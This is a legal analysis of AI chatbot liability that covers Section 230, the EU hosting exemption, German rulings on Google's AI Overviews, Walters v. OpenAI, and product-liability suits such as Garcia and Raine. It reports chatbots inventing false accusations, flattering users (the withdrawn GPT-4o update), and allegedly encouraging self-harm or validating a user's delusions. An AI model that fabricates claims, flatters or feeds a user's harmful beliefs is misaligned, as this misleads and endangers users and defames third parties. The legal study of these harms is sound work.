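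A settlement sets no precedent and admits no liability. For *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) interviewed law professors who gave different reasons for caution. Gregory Dickinson thought the companies had decent defences, especially the difficulty of proving that a particular feature harmed a particular person, but did not trust juries to accept such a subtle argument. Goldman said the trials were supposed to be a sample that showed both sides what the remaining cases were worth, and that the settlements were distorting that sample.

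A Ninth Circuit ruling in August 2026 may have added to the pressure. In *California v. Meta*, a three-judge panel held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity, so it may have to go through the whole trial first. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that services large and small will now have to fight long, expensive lawsuits over their users' speech. An AI company that raised Section 230 in the same courts would also have to wait to appeal, even if its argument was right.

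### The European hosting exemption

EU law draws a similar line but protects hosts less. Article 6 of the 2022 Digital Services Act covers services that store information provided by users at their request. A host is not liable for illegal content if it does not know about it, or if it removes or blocks it quickly after finding out. A claim for damages can also succeed if the host knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. A German forum that ignores a clear and well-founded complaint therefore loses an exemption that an American forum would keep. The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything their users post. The United Kingdom keeps a similar exemption from an older EU directive.

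A host can lose the exemption even if nobody has complained, if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The EU's Court of Justice developed this rule partly in two of the trade mark cases that Stability later relied on in London. In *Google France*, it said that any part Google played in drafting an advertisement's text would be relevant. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, it said that eBay could not rely on the exemption for offers it had promoted or helped the seller present better. eBay could therefore lose its protection as a host even if it had not "used" a trade mark itself.

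Recommending content does not necessarily count as an active role. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations were not enough to show that YouTube knew about particular illegal uploads. The Third Circuit took nearly the opposite view of TikTok. The Act deals with recommendation systems mainly by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design. The European Commission can fine a platform that fails to do so up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

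### Who provides a generated answer?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove a stain from a bath. The chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, which gives off chlorine gas, and the user is hurt.

The developer could argue that its chat window is like the blank text box in *Roommates.com*. It did not require the user to ask any particular question, and it did not invite a dangerous answer. *Lemmon* accepts that a company does not become the creator of content merely by supplying a neutral tool that users create it with. The model also learned about cleaning from text that other people wrote, and Section 230's definitions mention software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganise it.

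Search engines have won with arguments of this kind. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search result ran his name together with words from an unrelated child indecency case. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed text from elsewhere. A chatbot's answer could be seen as a longer and more fluent search result. A practical argument for immunity is that a company liable for every sentence might stop its chatbot from discussing medicine, crime or named people at all, much as the Prodigy ruling gave online services a reason to stop moderating.

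The comparison with the text box has a serious weakness. Roommates.com published what its users had typed, whereas the chatbot brought up bleach when its user had mentioned a stain but not bleach. Even if the prompt makes the user partly responsible for the answer, the developer can be partly responsible too, and under the statute partial responsibility removes its immunity. The definition about digesting content helps establish that the chatbot is an interactive computer service, but the developer must still show that the information came from someone else.

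Under Section 230, the victim can also normally sue whoever wrote the post. If the model composed the advice and no web page contains it, there is no such person, and it would be odd to call the injured user the author.

For an ordinary answer in the model's own words, the case against immunity seems clearly better. Other outputs need separate treatment, because the material contribution test looks for the source of the harmful part:

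- A user pastes in a neighbour's dangerous cleaning tip and asks for it in Spanish. The user supplied the harmful part, and an accurate translation adds nothing to the danger.
- The chatbot searches the web and quotes a dangerous tip word for word, with its source. This is close to an ordinary search result, and the developer has a good claim to immunity.
- The chatbot summarises a page that says never to mix the two products, and its summary leaves out "never". This is Kozinski's missing "not", and the developer has supplied the harmful part.

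The results are similar to those of the copyright cases, except when a model repeats a memorised passage. The Munich court treated OpenAI's choice of training data as one reason the output was OpenAI's own, but Section 230 protects choosing which of other people's writings to publish. A developer whose model recited a stranger's dangerous tip from memory could therefore argue that it had only selected the tip. But the stranger gave the tip to a website, not to the developer, so courts might not accept that it was "provided" for the chatbot.

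The European answer is simpler, because the hosting exemption covers only information provided by a user. The chatbot's user provided a question about a bath, and the company's system produced the answer. The Munich court reasoned the same way about Suno's songs. The next section discusses a Munich ruling on false statements in the summaries generated by Google's AI Overviews. An AI company may still be a host for some of what it stores, such as a document a user uploads or a conversation a user publishes through a link.

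American courts have said much less about generated text. During the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond picking or digesting content, so Section 230 does not protect them. His remark is not binding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. No federal appeals court seems to have settled the point since.

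One reason may be that AI companies have often preferred other defences. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it moved to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. OpenAI, sued over a shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court can rule on either argument without deciding who provided the chatbot's words.

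An AI company that lost Section 230 could still have some protection for speech under the First Amendment. In *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect that if Congress repealed the law, the First Amendment might still block some claims over decisions to publish other people's speech, though probably fewer than Section 230 does now. Its protection for text that no person wrote is less certain.

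## False statements: when an output is the provider's own speech

If a chatbot wrongly describes an honest firm as a fraud, the firm may lose customers even though nobody at the chatbot's provider saw the text. To win in court, the firm must persuade a judge to treat the text as the provider's own statement, and it may also have to prove that the provider was careless. German courts have mostly focused on whose statement it is. American defamation law puts more weight on carelessness and on whether a reader would have taken the words as fact.

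### A publisher mistaken for a scam

The leading German case is about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam". The overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". According to the text, the shop trapped customers in subscriptions, failed to unlock digital content they had paid for and often changed its name so that people could not identify it. The overview also included tips, such as refusing unjustified demands for payment. A search six days later produced a similar text, which added an accusation about surprise bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls.

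Both texts linked the publisher to two other companies, but according to a sworn statement, it had no connection with either. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The companies applied for a preliminary injunction, and LG München I (2026) granted most of it on 28 May. A different chamber of the court had decided GEMA's cases.

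### Three reasons why the words were Google's

German law lets the victim of such a statement demand that the *Störer* ("interferer") stop, without having to prove fault. A direct interferer causes the violation by their own conduct, while an indirect interferer only contributes to someone else's. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because it automatically displayed what other websites contained. The court held that it was a direct one. PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies three grounds for this in the judgment.

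One reason is that Google's system had put the results into its own words and order. It answered the query with a "yes", sorted the accusations under headings such as "typical scams" and added advice, and none of this structure came from the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and was the only one with influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. This is close to the reasoning about control in *GEMA v OpenAI*. But this reason alone would make Google responsible for a perfectly faithful summary too. The law firm Grünecker objects in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that search engines have always ranked and processed information automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should be enough to make it the search engine's own statement.

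None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the two companies or mentioned frequent changes of name, and the judges gave more weight to these accusations. They are harder for Google to answer because nobody else had made them.

The remaining ground, which follows from that, is a gap in protection. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites over statements they had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. This gap is a good reason not to extend older exceptions to cover the statement, though it cannot prove that Google made it.

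### The search engine and autocomplete precedents

Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court held that a search engine does not have to check pages before listing them. It reasoned that people need search engines to make sense of the internet, and that a general duty to check would threaten the search engines' existence. The operator also has no contact with the pages' authors, so it usually cannot find out who is right. The operator has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance.

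LG München I accepted this for links but not for overviews. Links already make the volume of data manageable, so people can do without overviews. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages the system based it on.

The point about convenience may not last if people come to rely on generated answers as they once did on lists of links. The point about checking should last longer, but comparing an answer with its sources exposes only invented claims, not false ones that the system copied accurately from an unreliable page.

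The 2013 ruling, which concerned the words that autocomplete suggests as someone types, looks like the better precedent for Google. The Federal Court of Justice treated the suggestions as the search engine operator's own because its program created the connections between words, but it required the operator to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich court replied that an overview goes much further because it gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question.

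The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. As a direct interferer, Google also could not use the hosting exemption.

### "Users can check"

Google also argued that readers could see the links, knew that the summary came from other websites, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the links could not explain accusations that the linked pages did not contain. It added that a person who makes a false statement is still liable even if others could disprove it with some research. German press law already protects people who read only the front page of a newspaper, provided the headline makes sense by itself. The court applied the same rule to the overview, which was a complete answer and contained no hint that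 it might be unreliable, although Google did offer some explanations behind a three-dot icon. The judges also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

Research on how readers behave mostly supports the court. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) refers to studies in which users almost never clicked on the sources. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms, which found that the top-ranked pages got 34.5% fewer clicks when an overview appeared. Both findings suggest that many people stop reading at the overview, though neither shows what effect a clear warning would have.

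Checking the sources may also be less informative than it sounds. The Decoder reports an analysis by the startup Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. On those figures, about 40% of all overviews were both correct and supported by their links, and a reader who found no support for an overview would usually be looking at a correct one.

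### What the publishers won and lost

The court treated the remark that the shop was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but much less if they rest on false facts, as this one did. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. It submitted bad customer reviews, but the court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. The reviewers had also complained about poor service, not about subscriptions they had entered unknowingly.

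The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first was to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. The second was to ban a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a dubious way. In the court's view, neither overview contained that statement, and readers could at most have inferred it. This is a little surprising, since the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends in very similar words.

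By then Google's system was showing different texts. The court held that the injunction was still necessary because the old accusations might return and Google had not given a binding promise to prevent that. Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000.

All of this is preliminary relief from a first-instance court. Google told Reuters in June that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (Jacqueline So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). There seems to have been no decision on an appeal by early December.

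### How far the text strays from its sources

Other German courts have reached related results by different routes. The regional court in Frankfurt dismissed a surgeon's claim over an AI Overview on 10 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that an objectively false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, but found that this overview was not false. This gives the Munich court some support, though the Frankfurt court did not have to decide how far liability would go because it dismissed the claim. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a ruling under unfair competition law by the higher regional court in Hamm, and sees the courts converging. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore rule on generated text before the Munich case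 reaches it.

A Berlin court ruled for Google on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume brand had objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google was not using the brand's trade marks in its own commercial communication, because users understood the text as a search format and every statement had a link to a matching search result.

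SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) treats the two rulings as compatible, because a text is more likely to be the provider's own the further it moves from its sources. Grünecker sees a real disagreement and prefers Berlin's approach, fearing that providers would otherwise block too much. Both views are partly right. The rulings differ on the facts and on the law, since a trade mark claim requires commercial use and a claim over a false accusation does not. But the Berlin judges accepted an argument that the Munich court rejected, that readers recognise when a text summarises other people's pages.

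### A false embezzlement claim in Georgia

The US Constitution limits defamation claims. To recover damages, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. The statement must also be one that a reasonable reader would take as fact.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, lost his claim because he did not meet these requirements. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, was using ChatGPT to study a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open links. After another try it invented a summary, and the conversation ended with ChatGPT falsely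 accusing Walters of embezzling money from the group. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it.

In May 2025, a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI before trial. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had said it could not read the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl knew about such errors and did not believe the accusation.

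Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued in effect that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would sometimes invent things. The judge thought this would amount to strict liability, and noted that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in its position would have done differently. Naming a particular precaution might have helped, such as a safeguard that stops the model from summarising any link it cannot open. A court could then have applied the Hand formula to it. Walters would still have had to prove actual malice, because he was a public figure. He had also suffered no actual loss.

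This is one trial court's ruling on facts that strongly favoured OpenAI, because the only reader was sceptical and checked the output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, filed a claim against Google in 2025 that was stronger on these points. The company said that customers cancelled contracts because an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021. They settled in August 2025, before any court decided who was right, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias.

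### Disclaimers, complaints and leading questions

The Munich and Georgia rulings differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. The publishers asked the court to stop a statement, and German law does not require fault for that. If they sued for damages, they would normally have to prove at least negligence, as Walters had to. American courts are reluctant to ban speech, so claimants there usually have to ask for money.

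A disclaimer can help an American developer because it affects how a reasonable reader understands the words and is evidence of care. It would probably help much less before the Munich court. A prominent warning would address the court's remark that the overview gave no hint of unreliability, but the author of a false statement would remain liable even if readers could check it. A general warning also does little for the victim, since someone who reads that a shop is a scam may remember that AI makes mistakes and still buy elsewhere.

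Complaints matter more in Germany. They can show that the provider had a chance to check the statement, though the court left open whether liability requires this. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who complained on the day he learned that Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes longer answers, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not change that. The regional court in Aachen then banned the answers in urgent proceedings. In the United States, a complaint mainly helps to prove fault, since a company that keeps generating a statement it knows is false looks at least careless. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, which also ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

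In both countries, the user's question matters less than one might expect. The search for Verlagshaus24 and "scam" was leading, but Google's autocomplete had suggested "scam". The Munich court noted this but held that the answer was at issue, not the query or the suggested word. The query did not dictate a false answer, and later overviews for the same search warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

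Riehl's persistence with the link counted in OpenAI's favour because it showed what he knew. That reasoning protects a developer only while the user is the only reader. If Riehl had printed the accusation, his readers would not have seen ChatGPT's warnings, and Walters could have sued Riehl for failing to check it.

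## Product liability in the United States: defective design and foreseeable misuse

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he never showed what a reasonable company would have done differently. That question is central to American product liability law, because a plaintiff who claims a design is defective usually has to describe a safer one. Product liability also lets a plaintiff avoid the dispute over whose words a chatbot produces, by suing over the training or the missing filter or age check that made a sentence likely, rather than over the sentence itself.

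Families have brought many of the AI cases so far, after a relative became attached to a chatbot and later died or became seriously ill. The main ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is an early procedural one in a case that has since settled. No American appeals court seems to have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

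### What the plaintiff has to prove

Product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. In general, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control, that the defect caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Many states have adopted Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the law. The section makes commercial sellers strictly liable for dangerously defective products but does not define "product". Its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The Restatement's 1998 successor covers tangible goods and other things that are distributed and used similarly, such as electricity. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product because it is not tangible, and neither is a chatbot. The developer of a hosted chatbot also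 keeps some control over it and can change it overnight, so the parties first have to establish which version the injured person used.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must pass the but-for test and also show "proximate cause", which excludes injuries too remotely connected with the defect. Death and physical injury clearly count as harm, but a purely financial loss usually does not. This would be a problem for the supplier in the file-deletion case, because missed orders are a financial loss. The supplier would have to persuade the court that its deleted records were property, and it is uncertain whether electronic data qualifies.

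Lawyers usually plead strict liability and negligence together. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, on behalf of a woman called Jane Doe, includes failure to warn under both. Negligence is a useful fallback because it does not require a product. In 2023 the judge overseeing California's social media cases rejected the strict liability claims but let the negligence claims proceed, and K.G.M. later won on negligence.

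### Two tests for a defective design

A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned a product, so every copy has it. Courts use two tests to identify design defects. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. For example, ordinary consumers know without an engineer's explanation that a car's brakes should work at low speed.

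The other test weighs the risks of the design against its usefulness. In the 1998 Restatement's version, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is close to the Hand formula, applied to the difference between two designs. If P₁ is the probability of the accident with the actual design, P₂ the probability with the alternative, L the loss and B the cost of switching, the actual design is defective when

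B < (P₁ − P₂) × L

B includes whatever usefulness the product would lose.

California, where most of the OpenAI cases are, lets plaintiffs prove a design defect under either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California Supreme Court decision, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs in AI cases considerably, because the developer holds the test results. The court later limited the consumer expectations test to matters that jurors can judge from ordinary experience. Florida's Supreme Court returned to the consumer expectations test in 2015 and refused to require plaintiffs to show an alternative design, though they may still offer one.

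Claims about a chatbot could fall on either side of California's limit. Jurors can probably decide without expert help that a chatbot should not encourage a distressed child to self-harm, but whether it should have detected distress that the child was hiding is a much more technical question.

### What a safer model would look like

An age check is the easiest alternative to describe because it does not change the model. The company could ask for a document or estimate the user's age from their behaviour. Adults would lose some privacy, and the software would mistake some of them for children. The plaintiff would also have to address the possibility that a determined teenager would have got past the check.

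In a crisis referral, software looks for signs of danger and responds, usually with a helpline number. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and that the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it would catch 900 crises and raise 9,990 false alarms, about 11 for each crisis it catches. The false alarms would do little harm if a flag only displayed a phone number, but if it ended the conversation, they would cut off many people who are writing a novel or grieving for a friend. A plaintiff can therefore argue more easily that a product should have included a referral than a shutdown, even though a shutdown might prevent more harm.

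Changing the training goal alters the model's behaviour in every conversation. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Someone injured by such an update could point to the previous version, which had already been in use, as an alternative design.

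Different training data is the hardest alternative design to prove. A developer could leave out romantic role-play or texts that glorify self-harm, but the model may need some training on these subjects to recognise when a user is in danger. Retraining a large model is also far too expensive for a family suing over a death. Their expert could test the idea on a smaller open model, but the developer would reply that its own model behaves differently.

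Because outputs vary by chance, a single better answer from the alternative model proves very little. An expert could feed the recorded conversation to both models thousands of times and compare how often each gives a dangerous reply. This test is still imperfect, because a different early reply would have changed what the user typed next.

Companies often add safeguards after someone has sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character Technologies stopped minors from having open-ended chats on its app. Federal courts let plaintiffs use such changes to show that a disputed safeguard was feasible, but not to prove that the earlier design was defective. California's state courts have allowed them as proof of a defect in strict liability cases since 1974, but do not allow them as proof of negligence. If a California judge decides that ChatGPT is not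 a product, the family may lose both its strict liability claim and some of its best evidence.

### Warnings

A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if its maker failed to warn about a danger. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers dangers that the maker knew about or that the scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff ignored an existing warning label or already knew the risk.

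Megan Garcia, who sued in Florida, said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers. The judge found this sufficient at that stage. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, doubted whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since her son was the one who used the app. But parents can see an app's age rating before a child installs it, and until August 2024 this one was rated suitable from age twelve.

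### Misuse that the maker should expect

The law requires manufacturers to design for reasonably foreseeable uses, including careless ones and ones the manual forbids. Manufacturers know, for example, that people stand on chairs and open paint tins with screwdrivers. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking took a Ford sports car above 100 miles per hour, and a tyre failed. The car could easily reach that speed, but the tyres Ford had fitted were not safe at it. A federal appeals court held Ford liable for failing to warn adequately, because a buyer of such a car could be expected to drive it fast.

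Unforeseeable misuse can excuse the maker completely. In California, the misuse must be so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a court should regard it as the sole cause of the injury. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce the victim's recovery under the rules on dividing damages discussed later.

The distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse is hard on developers of popular chatbots. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so a habit shared by only one user in a million would involve about 700 people. The developer also tests for misuse before release and forbids many kinds of it in its terms, so it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee them. Connecting a recipe chatbot to an insulin pump would be a better example of unforeseeable misuse than almost anything a user might type.

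If a misuse was foreseeable, the developer cannot use it as an excuse, but foreseeability alone does not prove that the product was defective. A developer can foresee that someone will eventually get past its safeguards and still have designed them well enough. Knives, for example, are legal to sell even though everybody knows that people cut themselves with them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

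Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to a complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he fell in love with one of them and became withdrawn. He died in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

Anne Conway, the federal judge in Orlando, had to assume that the allegations were true. The complaint described characters that stuttered, said "Uhm" and insisted they were real people. Users can create characters by writing a name and a description, so the company might have been able to blame whoever wrote them. But the complaint alleged that such characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

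The company said its app was a service, not a product. Conway started from the rule that ideas, words and images are generally not products. Courts had applied this rule when they refused to hold the makers of violent video games strictly liable for killings that the games had allegedly inspired. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway therefore treated the company's app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

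Her examples of design were the missing age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the programmed human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide were content. She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

The line between design and content is clear for an age check, which a company can add without reading any messages. It is less clear for a filter, which has to read messages to work. A training goal is the hardest example because it is a design choice whose only visible effect is on the words. Goldman thinks the distinction fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The age check shows that this is too sweeping, but it is a serious objection to treating flattery as a mere design feature.

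Conway also found that the company could owe Sewell a duty of care. Garcia conceded that the company had never had physical custody of him, which is the usual basis in Florida for a duty to prevent suicide. The judge relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

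Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway said that using technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that the model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. Conway let the claim proceed. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

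Goldman feared that this could make any developer strictly liable for every service built on its model, and that developers would respond by refusing to let other companies use their models. The allegations in Garcia went well beyond an ordinary sale of access, so the ruling on participation does not necessarily apply to developers that only sell access. But the other route to liability does support Goldman's fear, because the developer of a defective model can be liable even if it did not help the deployer.

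The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted in the wrongdoing. In 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, citing its safety policies, and its staff had warned that people might read too much into such a system's words. This cautious decision later became evidence that Google knew of the danger.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. In January 2026 they agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms, before any jury had considered whether the design was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites the case as confirmation that courts are extending design-based reasoning from social media to AI, but one trial judge's early ruling is rather weak evidence of that.

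### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16 and had used ChatGPT for months. They blame the design of GPT-4o, which they say stored personal details, imitated empathy and was too agreeable. They also say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

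In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use. Its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

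The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weak, because OpenAI had banned that use, written safeguards against it and built software to detect it. A 16-year-old ignoring terms of service is also about as foreseeable as a driver speeding. The terms may matter more to the argument that Adam or his parents share the fault.

The 100 referrals are stronger evidence for OpenAI. ChatGPT already made crisis referrals, so the Raines cannot simply propose them as their alternative design. They have to argue for something more intrusive, such as refusing to continue the subject, ending the conversation or alerting a parent. OpenAI can reply that cutting off a distressed teenager may leave him more alone. But the number of referrals also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger, so the Raines can ask why its response did not change.

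No jury has heard these arguments yet. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request to do so, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases and stopped further challenges to the complaints until a judge had been assigned to run the cases.

The plaintiffs who asked for coordination say they were all harmed by the same design features, including ChatGPT's lasting memory, human mannerisms, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and availability at any hour. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the request are over deaths, two of them involving minors. The others include claims for psychological harm. Coordination lets one judge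 handle the shared questions about design, but each plaintiff must still prove that the design caused the harm in their own case.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco in October. By early December there seemed to be no ruling in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design is defective.

Two more suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of Adams' estate, is the plaintiff in one of the twelve coordinated cases. Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Its lawyers say ChatGPT validated his false belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

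OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault, and no ruling on that question seems to have followed.

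### A service, its words and a person's own act

OpenAI and Character Technologies have three substantial defences, and no court has finally decided any of them for a chatbot. Judge Conway rejected the argument that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, but only for part of Garcia's claims and only at the start of the case. She left open whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment.

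A chatbot is a service, because like a lawyer it gives each person a different answer to a different question. A lawyer is liable for bad advice only if the lawyer was careless. The best precedent for developers may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two collectors relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous mushroom and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the book's paper and ink were a product but the false information was not. If the information in a printed mushroom guide is not a product for this purpose, a chatbot's advice about mushrooms probably should not be either.

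The same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and a book to instructions for using one, and suggested that software that fails might be treated like a chart. A chatbot's facts about mushrooms resemble the book, while its memory, age checks and tendency to agree look more like the workings of an instrument. Even if developers persuaded courts that a chatbot is not a product, most cases would continue because the plaintiffs also claim negligence.

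According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies argued that its characters' words are speech and that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company relied on its users' right to receive those words, and Judge Conway agreed that it could assert this right for them. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt that a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to AI.

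FIRE, a free speech organisation, called this approach unduly narrow in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Goldman wrote more bluntly that words strung together are obviously speech and that the real question is who the speaker is. That seems right, but claiming to be the speaker would give the company the same Section 230 problem that TikTok had. Relying on the listener's rights avoids that problem for now.

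Treating the output as speech would also not protect every design decision. Garcia argued that age checks are not speech. Goldman replied that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. A month later, in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. The decision does not cover ordinary chatbots, but a general First Amendment objection to age checks no longer works.

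OpenAI can argue that someone else's decision caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation. Under a 1960 California decision, a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but may be liable if the carelessness produced an impulse the person could not control. Liability is easier to establish if the defendant intentionally caused serious distress. OpenAI can add that the vast majority of its users talk to the same model without coming to harm, and that a person may have been ill long before the first conversation.

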